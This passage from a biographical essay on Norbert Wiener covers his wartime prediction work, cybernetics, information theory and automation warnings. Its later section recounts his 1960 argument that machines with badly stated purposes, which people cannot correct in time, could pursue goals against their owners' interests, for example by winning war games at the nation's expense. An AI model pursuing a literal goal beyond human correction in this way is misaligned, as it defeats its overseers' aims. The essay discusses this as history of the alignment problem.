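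The filter is easiest to understand when it cleans up a complete recording and can use data from before and after each moment. If the signal and the noise are uncorrelated, the filter multiplies each frequency by *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *S* and *N* are the powers of the signal and the noise at that frequency. It keeps 90 percent of an oscillation where the signal has nine times the power of the noise, and 10 percent where the ratio is reversed. Prediction is harder because it can use only past data. Wiener dealt with this by splitting the spectrum into two factors, one of which corresponds to a filter that responds only to the past.

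An example without noise shows how quickly a forecast loses its value. Take a quantity that varies around an average of 0 with variance 1, and let its correlation with its own past fall by a factor of 0.9 per step. The autocorrelation at *k* steps is then 0.9^*k*. The best linear forecast *h* steps ahead is 0.9^*h* times the present value, with no weight on older values. This satisfies the equation, because 0.9^*h* × 0.9^*u* = 0.9^(*h* + *u*). The mean squared error is 1 − 0.9^(2*h*):

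- One step ahead, the forecast is 0.9 times the present value and the error is 19 percent of the variance.
- Ten steps ahead, the forecast is about 0.35 times the present value and the error is about 88 percent of the variance.

At ten steps the forecast is therefore only slightly better than always guessing the average. Assuming that the present value will not change gives a larger error, about 130 percent. No linear rule can reduce the error below 88 percent, because the past values do not contain the information needed to do so.

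The method also requires the averages to stay much the same from one flight to the next. Wiener knew that mean squared error was a poor measure of gunnery. A shell that bursts a mile from its target is no more useless than one that bursts 100 yards away, but its squared error is about 310 times as large. He used the measure because he had found no manageable way to maximize hits directly.

### The laboratory and the recorded flights

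Bigelow built an apparatus to imitate an aircraft's irregular track. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The control set the speed of the second spot instead of its position, and a mechanism deliberately distorted the feel of the control, so that nobody could follow the first spot accurately. An electrical circuit then predicted the operator's errors. Wiener reports that he set the circuit's constants beforehand, from the autocorrelation of earlier runs, although Galison describes a machine that learned each pilot's habits during the run.

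In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the predictor to members of the committee's fire-control section. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories operated it and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read." Warren Weaver, the mathematician who headed the section, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle." According to Najafi and Galison, the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, while a shell could take 20 seconds to arrive.

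The section wanted data on real flights, so the two men toured military bases and laboratories. At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Antiaircraft Artillery Board gave them the tracks of test flights 303 and 304. Wiener computed weights for eleven positions, one second apart, to predict 20 seconds ahead. The spectrum of flight 303 had a marked gap at a period of about 13.5 seconds, so he attributed slower variations to the aircraft and faster ones to the tracking.

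Wiener compared the results with those of a much simpler method by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which extends a straight line from a past position through the present one. If the past position is from 10 seconds ago, the predicted position 20 seconds ahead is three times the present position minus twice the past one. For an aircraft that was 1,000 meters along its course 10 seconds ago and is now at 2,500 meters, the prediction is 7,500 − 2,000 = 5,500 meters.

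On flight 303, which supplied the weights, Wiener's prediction was closer to the true position 67 percent of the time. It scored only 43 hits, though, against 41 for the simple method. On flight 304, with the same weights, it scored 48 against 53. In January 1943 Wiener reported another comparison, in which he used his statistics to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method and no longer limited himself to ten seconds of past data:

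| Flight | Bode's method, fixed past position | Bode's method, position 10 seconds ago | Wiener's statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 hits | 22 hits | 23 hits |
| 304 | 35 hits | 55 hits | 49 hits |
| Total | 41 hits | 77 hits | 72 hits |

Wiener could find statistics that slightly improved the score on either flight, but not on both at once. He thought the method failed mainly because an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing course in 20 seconds, whether or not the pilot means to. It would almost certainly do better over shorter times. But at short range the army used light, rapid-firing guns whose tracer shells showed the gunner where to correct, and these hardly needed an elaborate instrument. He advised the committee to concentrate on equipment that was quick to make and simple to use. A proper test of his method would need tens or hundreds of flights, which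 would take too long to help in the war.

The committee ended the project in January 1943. Mindell finds this odd, because Wiener's two contracts had cost only about $30,000, less than a third of one percent of the fire-control budget. He wonders whether the officials distrusted a nonconforming, left-leaning Jewish professor, but admits that the documents do not confirm it. Wiener's own report is enough to explain the decision, because in it he conceded that the method had no practical use in fire control at the time. Bigelow had told Weaver the same thing in November, three weeks before the report, and doubted that Wiener could bring himself to say so.

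Bell Laboratories' M-9 director, an electrical computer that aimed antiaircraft guns, had more success. Together with radar and shells that exploded when they came near a target, it shot down 1,286 German V-1 flying bombs between 17 July and 31 August 1944. Engineers had designed it before Wiener had his results. It assumed level flight, which suited a pilotless bomb.

### The report and Kolmogorov

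Wiener had set out the general theory in a restricted report of February 1942, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. Readers called it the "Yellow Peril," after its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. The report combined statistics with communication engineering, treating a message, a radar track or an economic record as a time series with a spectrum. Several of the committee's researchers extended the work. After the report was openly published in 1949, it became a foundation of the engineering theory of estimation and control. Although Weaver had doubts about the device, he predicted in 1944 that the theory of smoothing would be one of the group's outstanding contributions.

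Kolmogorov had found an essentially similar method somewhat earlier. Wiener acknowledged this in his final report and said that he had learned of it only when his own work was well under way. Segal recalls mentioning Kolmogorov's work to Wiener by chance at a meeting. Kolmogorov has priority for the basic mathematics, but he soon left the subject, while Wiener developed the treatment of noise and the engineering.

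### Feedback and purpose

The operator of an antiaircraft gun sees how far the sight is from the aircraft, turns a wheel to reduce the gap, sees what gap remains and turns the wheel again. This is feedback, in which a system uses information about its results to correct what it does next. To analyze the whole loop, Wiener needed to describe its human and mechanical parts in the same terms, and by the spring of 1942 he was treating the operator as one of its elements.

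Feedback can also make a system unstable. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees to one side of its target. If each correction removes half the remaining error, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. If each correction is instead 2.2 times the error, the gun overshoots further each time, and the errors are 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 and so on.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, compared such swings to those caused by a disorder of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. A patient with this disorder shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The analogy made this a reasonable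 hypothesis, but they offered no measurements to support it.

The paper is mostly a classification of behavior, which it defines as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, so that the same terms apply to animals and machines. Each row of the table divides the class in the middle column of the row above:

| Question | Yes | No |
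|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its action? | Active: an animal moving | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Is the action directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a clock, which runs in an orderly way toward no final state |
| Do signals from the goal correct the action on the way? | Feedback: a hand lifting a glass | No feedback: a snake's strike, too fast to correct |
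| Does the object allow for the goal's future position? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Not predictive: an amoeba moving toward a source |

Predictions also differ in order, meaning the number of paths that must be predicted. The cat predicts one path, while a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

An action is purposeful, on this definition, if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal." The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Philosophers had distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues limited the word to purpose controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides the correction. A torpedo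 steers by the signals it receives now, so its future hit does not cause its present movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues were not fully consistent, though. They stated that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back" and then set up a class of purposeful behavior without it.

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that a motionless object would "behave" whenever things moved around it, and that the paper had left "correlation" undefined. As Najafi and Galison retell the argument, a brick that falls and kills a passerby also reaches a definite correlation with another object, as does a clock that breaks down exactly at midnight on New Year's Eve. A roulette wheel, which the paper had used as a model of purposelessness, would become purposeful if someone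 added a lead weight.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but called it passive, unlike a guided missile. They also maintained that, for scientific study, human beings do not differ from machines. With this answer, they gave up the broad definition as a guide to what people usually mean by purpose. The narrower idea of feedback fits the examples better, because it distinguishes a torpedo, which turns to follow a ship, from the brick, which falls in the same place even if the passerby steps aside. But feedback does not cover every human purpose. A prospector can search for gold in a hill that contains none, and no signal from the gold can guide the search.

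### The wartime origin of cybernetics

Galison argues that cybernetics grew out of Wiener's image of the enemy pilot. The gunner could not question the pilot, so Wiener treated the pilot and aircraft together as a closed box, known only by its movements. He then described the gunner the same way, and later human beings in general. Segal places the beginnings of cybernetics in the later 1930s, when Wiener was discussing memory and learning in machines with students and colleagues, and sees the prediction work as a natural application of existing mathematics.

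Segal's date fits some of the background. Wiener had long worked on electrical networks, and as a boy he had visited the laboratory of Walter Cannon, a friend of his father's who later described how the body keeps conditions such as temperature steady. Rosenblueth was Cannon's associate. But the central idea of feedback seems to have come later, because Wiener recalled that he had not thoroughly understood it when he designed networks in the 1930s. Documents from the period, cited by Mindell, show that he turned to servomechanisms in late 1940 and to the human operator in 1942.

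Galison is therefore right that the war mattered, but he probably overstates the importance of the enemy pilot. Wiener's report deals mainly with aircraft trying to fly straight, and both recorded flights were American tests. In his letter of January 1943, Wiener concluded that deliberate evasion at high altitude was not worth trying to predict. Of the people in the loop, engineers could study only their own gunner, and they were already doing so. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, urged Weaver to have the human being studied "as a servo." A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analyzed the operator's eye, brain and muscles as parts of a negative feedback system.

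Wiener later claimed credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering." Mindell objects that Bode had published related work in 1940 and that Wiener rarely cited the engineers who had developed feedback theory before him. Mindell is right about the engineering. Wiener's own contribution was to connect feedback theory to physiology and a general account of purpose, and he was free to publish, unlike the engineers still under military secrecy.

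## Cybernetics, public positions and memoirs, 1944–1964

After the war, Wiener's ideas about feedback spread through the Macy conferences, ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored between 1946 and 1953. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, chaired them. The members, who included mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists, psychiatrists, anthropologists and sociologists, discussed how systems regulate themselves. At the first meeting, in New York in March 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann explained digital computers, and Wiener explained feedback and goal-seeking machines.

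Two of the members, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, urged Wiener to apply his theory to the problems of society. He declined because social conditions change too quickly for his statistics, which needed long runs of data gathered under steady conditions, as his work on aircraft had shown.

Wiener seems to have attended for the last time in 1950. In the winter of 1951–52 he broke off relations with McCulloch, who was about to move to MIT, and with Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician who had come there to work with Wiener. Explanations for the break conflict. The neurophysiologist Patrick Wall guessed that McCulloch had given Wiener a mixture of established facts and his own conjectures about the brain. In Wall's account, Wiener built a theory on them, physiologists at a congress rejected it, and he concluded that McCulloch had deliberately misled him. Other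 accounts trace the break to a joking letter by Pitts and a colleague, which Wiener took as an insult. Neither story is well enough documented to settle the matter. Wiener lost his closest collaborators on the brain, and Pitts's career declined after the break.

### The argument of *Cybernetics*

Wiener wrote much of *Cybernetics* (1948) in Mexico, where he was working with Rosenblueth. He took the name from the Greek *kybernetes*, "steersman," which is also the source, through Latin, of "governor," the term for the device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had published an early analysis of governors in 1868. Wiener learned only later that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the name for the science of government.

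The book treats nerves and machines together because both handle signals. A nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a switch is either on or off. McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that idealized cells of this kind can carry out logical operations. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if one active input is enough. An input that prevents firing supplies "not." A computer can therefore use switches to do what a network of these cells does. In a passage later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener added that a computer's input need not be numbers. It could take readings from thermometers or photoelectric cells and send its results to motors, acting as the central nervous system of an automatic machine.

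To compare such different systems, Wiener needed a measure of the signals themselves. If someone knows only that a number lies between 0 and 1, and then learns that it lies in a particular interval, the information gained is

−log₂ (length of the new interval / length of the old one)

Learning which eighth of the range contains the number therefore gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, as much information as the answers to three yes-or-no questions that each halve the range.

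The measure also applies to noisy signals. If a signal and the noise added to it are independent and normally distributed, with variances *S* and *N*, one observation gives ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits about the signal. With *S* = 3 and *N* = 1, this is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. The Wiener filter's best estimate of the signal then has a mean squared error of *SN*/(*S* + *N*) = 0.75, a quarter of the signal's variance, so the typical error is half as large as before the observation.

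Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published his theory of communication in the same year. For a source whose messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, he defined the average information per message as

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time gives only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Wiener's general formula has the opposite sign from Shannon's because Wiener measured how much a person knows, while Shannon measured how uncertain the person is beforehand. Both formulas give the same amount of information gained.

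Shannon took the theory much further. He proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, below which suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired. *Cybernetics* contains no comparable theorem. Segal credits both men with establishing information theory as a field, but says that Shannon's school probably supplied the main evidence that Wiener's ideas had practical relevance. He also names earlier contributors, especially Ralph Hartley, a communication engineer who had proposed a logarithmic measure in 1928.

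### Reception and later technical work

*Cybernetics* became a best seller and made Wiener a public figure. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal gave the harshest assessment of it in *Wiener, Norbert*, his entry in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*. He called the book badly organized even by Wiener's standards, a collection of misprints, false mathematical statements, "splendid but unrelated ideas, and logical absurdities." He thought it sad that Wiener owed most of his fame to the book, and believed that people with no grasp of the mathematics had learned from it to decorate their writing with formulas. He granted that it had popularized useful ideas such as feedback, and that few reviewers had objected seriously at the time.

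Segal values cybernetics for its breadth and its usefulness as a guide to experiment, not for "any difficult or incisive technical accomplishment." Levinson largely agrees. In 1964 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin credited Wiener with a fundamental mathematical victory in explaining how machines could think. Levinson replies that cybernetics is too broad to be proved like a mathematical theory, and that most of Wiener's work in it was not mathematical.

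These judgments are more compatible than their tone suggests, because a book can be a poor treatise and still give people in separate fields a common vocabulary. According to another encyclopedia article, also titled *Wiener, Norbert*, the book encouraged psychologists to analyze thinking and memory as information processing, and much work on computer simulation of behavior followed. The book also influenced neurophysiology in Britain. Soviet critics first condemned cybernetics as bourgeois heresy, but the Soviet Union later founded institutes for it.

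Freudenthal is too severe, though, in calling Wiener's biological research abortive. In 1946 Wiener and Rosenblueth published a simple mathematical model of how a wave of excitation can circulate in heart muscle. After the wave passes, the muscle cannot respond again for a short time. If the wave travels at 0.5 meters a second and this resting period lasts 0.2 seconds, the stretch of unresponsive muscle behind the wave is 0.1 meters long. On a closed path shorter than that, the wave reaches muscle that cannot yet respond, and it stops. On a longer path it can circulate indefinitely and disrupt the heart's normal rhythm, which explains why a disturbance can persist after its cause has gone.

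Wiener also returned to the mathematics of Brownian motion. In lectures published as *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958), he showed how to identify an unknown device by feeding it random noise. Suppose a device turns an input *x* into *ax* + *b*(*x*² − 1), where *a* and *b* are unknown and *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the output times *x* is then *a*, and the average of the output times (*x*² − 1) is 2*b*. Each part can be measured separately because the parts are uncorrelated, as in "The Homogeneous Chaos." Wiener's version also covered devices whose output depends on past inputs. Segal thinks the 1958 book was probably the most important of the later books. Levinson prefers the joint work that extended prediction theory to several related signals.

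### Missiles and automatic factories

In late 1946 a research scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper, probably the 1942 report on prediction, for a project on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He conceded that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously seeks it, but argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act." In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain.

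Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the project, because the company could get the paper from the government. He was protesting "pro forma" to raise the issue in public. He added that he did not expect to publish anything that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists."

The letter overstates its case when it says that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians. They can also shoot down bombers, which was the purpose of Wiener's own war work. He also did not keep the theory to himself, since he let the prediction report appear as a book in 1949. His stand is more convincing as a decision about whom he would work for. He accepted no more military work or government money, although cybernetics was a by-product of the war, as Triclot observes in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) also identifies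 the atomic bomb as a starting point for his criticism of technology.

His other main worry was unemployment. In *Cybernetics* he had argued that machines devalued human muscle in the first industrial revolution and would now devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions. In a letter of 13 August 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the president of the American auto workers' union, that factories could soon run with very few workers. He had turned down a company that wanted his advice on such machinery. He offered to support the union whether it tried to secure the profits of automation for labor or preferred to suppress the idea.

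Wiener warned a general audience about automation in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept the conditions of slave labor. He expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory work, and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He thought farm workers were safer for the time being, because they had to cover a lot of ground and deal with varied crops and weather.

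No such collapse came in his lifetime. Wiener was sometimes more hopeful. In a paper of the early 1950s on the future of automatic machinery, he wrote that the machine age might bring one of the greatest periods of prosperity and culture if people kept control of their means of production. He objected mainly to leaving the outcome to the market.

### The purpose put into the machine

In December 1959 Wiener lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal *Science* published a version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he set out to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Those who held this belief inferred that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

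His main evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights. Suppose it adds 5 points for a captured piece and 1 point for each additional move available to it afterwards. A capture that leaves four fewer moves available scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the program ranks it above a move that changes nothing. A learning program also uses the record of earlier games to adjust its weights to fit the games that were won. If it raises the second weight to 2, the same capture scores 5 − 8 = −3 and ranks below the move that changes nothing. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play the program could beat the man who had written it.

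The designer of a game-playing machine could in principle work out why it made each move, but that might take much longer than the game and come too late to prevent damage. The power to switch a machine off is of little use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to do it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls because he cannot sense the position of his body.

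He then turned to the goals people give machines, which he compared to the wish in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw." A man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules of the game did not match the nation's real aims. Wiener concluded that if we cannot intervene once a machine has started, we must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we want.

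The danger therefore requires both a badly stated purpose and a machine that people cannot correct in time. The bottle manufacturer could save himself by checking his inventory every week. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, cite the passage as an early version of the problem of making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Wiener had held the idea for at least a decade. In a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, which the paper never printed, he had warned that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do." According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the editor rejected two drafts and then asked for the first one back to combine them, and Wiener gave up.

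Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September (extracts appear in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in," apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion.

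Samuel was right that he had supplied the rule by which his program changed its weights, but this does not answer Wiener's main argument, which does not require the machine to have a will. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by following instructions exactly. Wiener saw the trouble in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can write the rules without foreseeing everything that follows from them. Wiener had invited Samuel's reply, though, by talking of slaves who dominate their masters and of machines that might take control of mankind.

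Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind when he wrote *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He said that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was judging the computers of 1981, while Wiener had warned about machines too fast for people to supervise. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger lay in people's "intellectual laziness," their failure to think about what should be left to machines and what should not.

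### The memoirs

*Ex-Prodigy* (1953) covers Wiener's family, education and search for work, up to his arrival at MIT. *I Am a Mathematician* (1956) continues through his mathematical work, the war, cybernetics and his travels in Europe, China, Mexico and India. He explained that he wrote them to think out what his career had meant and to reach emotional peace.

He also wanted to show that his career was unified. In a passage quoted by MacTutor, he says that "a single thread" connects all his scientific interests. Brownian motion led him to probability and then to a more general harmonic analysis. Together with the engineering problems he met at MIT, these led to the theory of communication and finally to cybernetics, which he calls "in essence a statistical approach to the theory of communication." In *I Am a Mathematician* he goes back further, to "The Theory of Ignorance," an essay he wrote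 before he was eleven on the impossibility of certain knowledge.

The mathematical part of this claim is well supported. Wiener's 1942 prediction theory uses the autocorrelation and spectrum from his 1930 work and the equation he had solved with Hopf, and his measure of information treats messages as random in the same way. Levinson agrees that cybernetics was not a sudden change of direction. But Wiener's work developed less continuously than it appears in retrospect. Freudenthal thinks that random processes and harmonic analysis remained "loose ends" in his thought until the late 1930s. The claim also leaves out feedback, which came from control engineering and physiology and which most readers would consider the center of cybernetics.

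Levinson calls the memoirs "entirely honest but also entirely subjective." He thought Wiener had been too kind to some colleagues and unfairly harsh to others, as in the quarrel with Harvard. He also noticed that none of the sixteen people Wiener thanked for criticizing the manuscript of *Ex-Prodigy* was a mathematician. Freudenthal liked the books for their frankness and saw no false modesty in them, but concluded that Wiener "never had the slightest idea" of how others saw him. He wanted a good biography to balance them. Segal relies on the memoirs for Wiener's motives and often sets letters from the time beside them. This is sensible, because the memoirs are excellent evidence of what Wiener felt but weaker evidence of what other people intended.

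### Last year

Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), grew out of lectures on cybernetics and religion. Its title refers to the clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. In the book, whose preface is dated 30 August 1963, Wiener discussed machines that learn or reproduce themselves and the division of work between people and machines. A program that beats its designer at checkers raises an old religious question, whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. For reproduction, he drew on his work with random noise. If a device's response to noise shows how it will respond to any input, a second device can use that response to imitate the first. He also repeated his warning about magic that grants wishes literally. Freudenthal thought the book would have suited a lesser mathematician better as a farewell.

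On 13 January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson presented Wiener with the National Medal of Science for 1963. The citation, as quoted by Segal, praised Wiener for "marvelously versatile contributions, profoundly original," in pure and applied mathematics and for "penetrating boldly into the engineering and biological sciences."

Wiener had hesitated to accept the honor because he had opposed such awards for most of his life. He had resigned from the National Academy of Sciences in 1941, after about eight years as a member, calling medals and prizes "an abomination" in his letter. Levinson mistakenly states that he resigned quickly. But Wiener was pleased with the citation. He was surprised to learn that the American Mathematical Society had helped to propose him, and he could hardly believe that a Princeton mathematician had drafted the text.

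He then left for Europe, where he had a visiting position in the Netherlands. On 18 March 1964, during a lecture tour of Scandinavia with his wife, he died of a heart attack in Stockholm at sixty-nine, after collapsing in a speech laboratory. The following year *God and Golem, Inc.* won the National Book Award in Science, Philosophy and Religion, a new category at the time, according to Brain Pickings.
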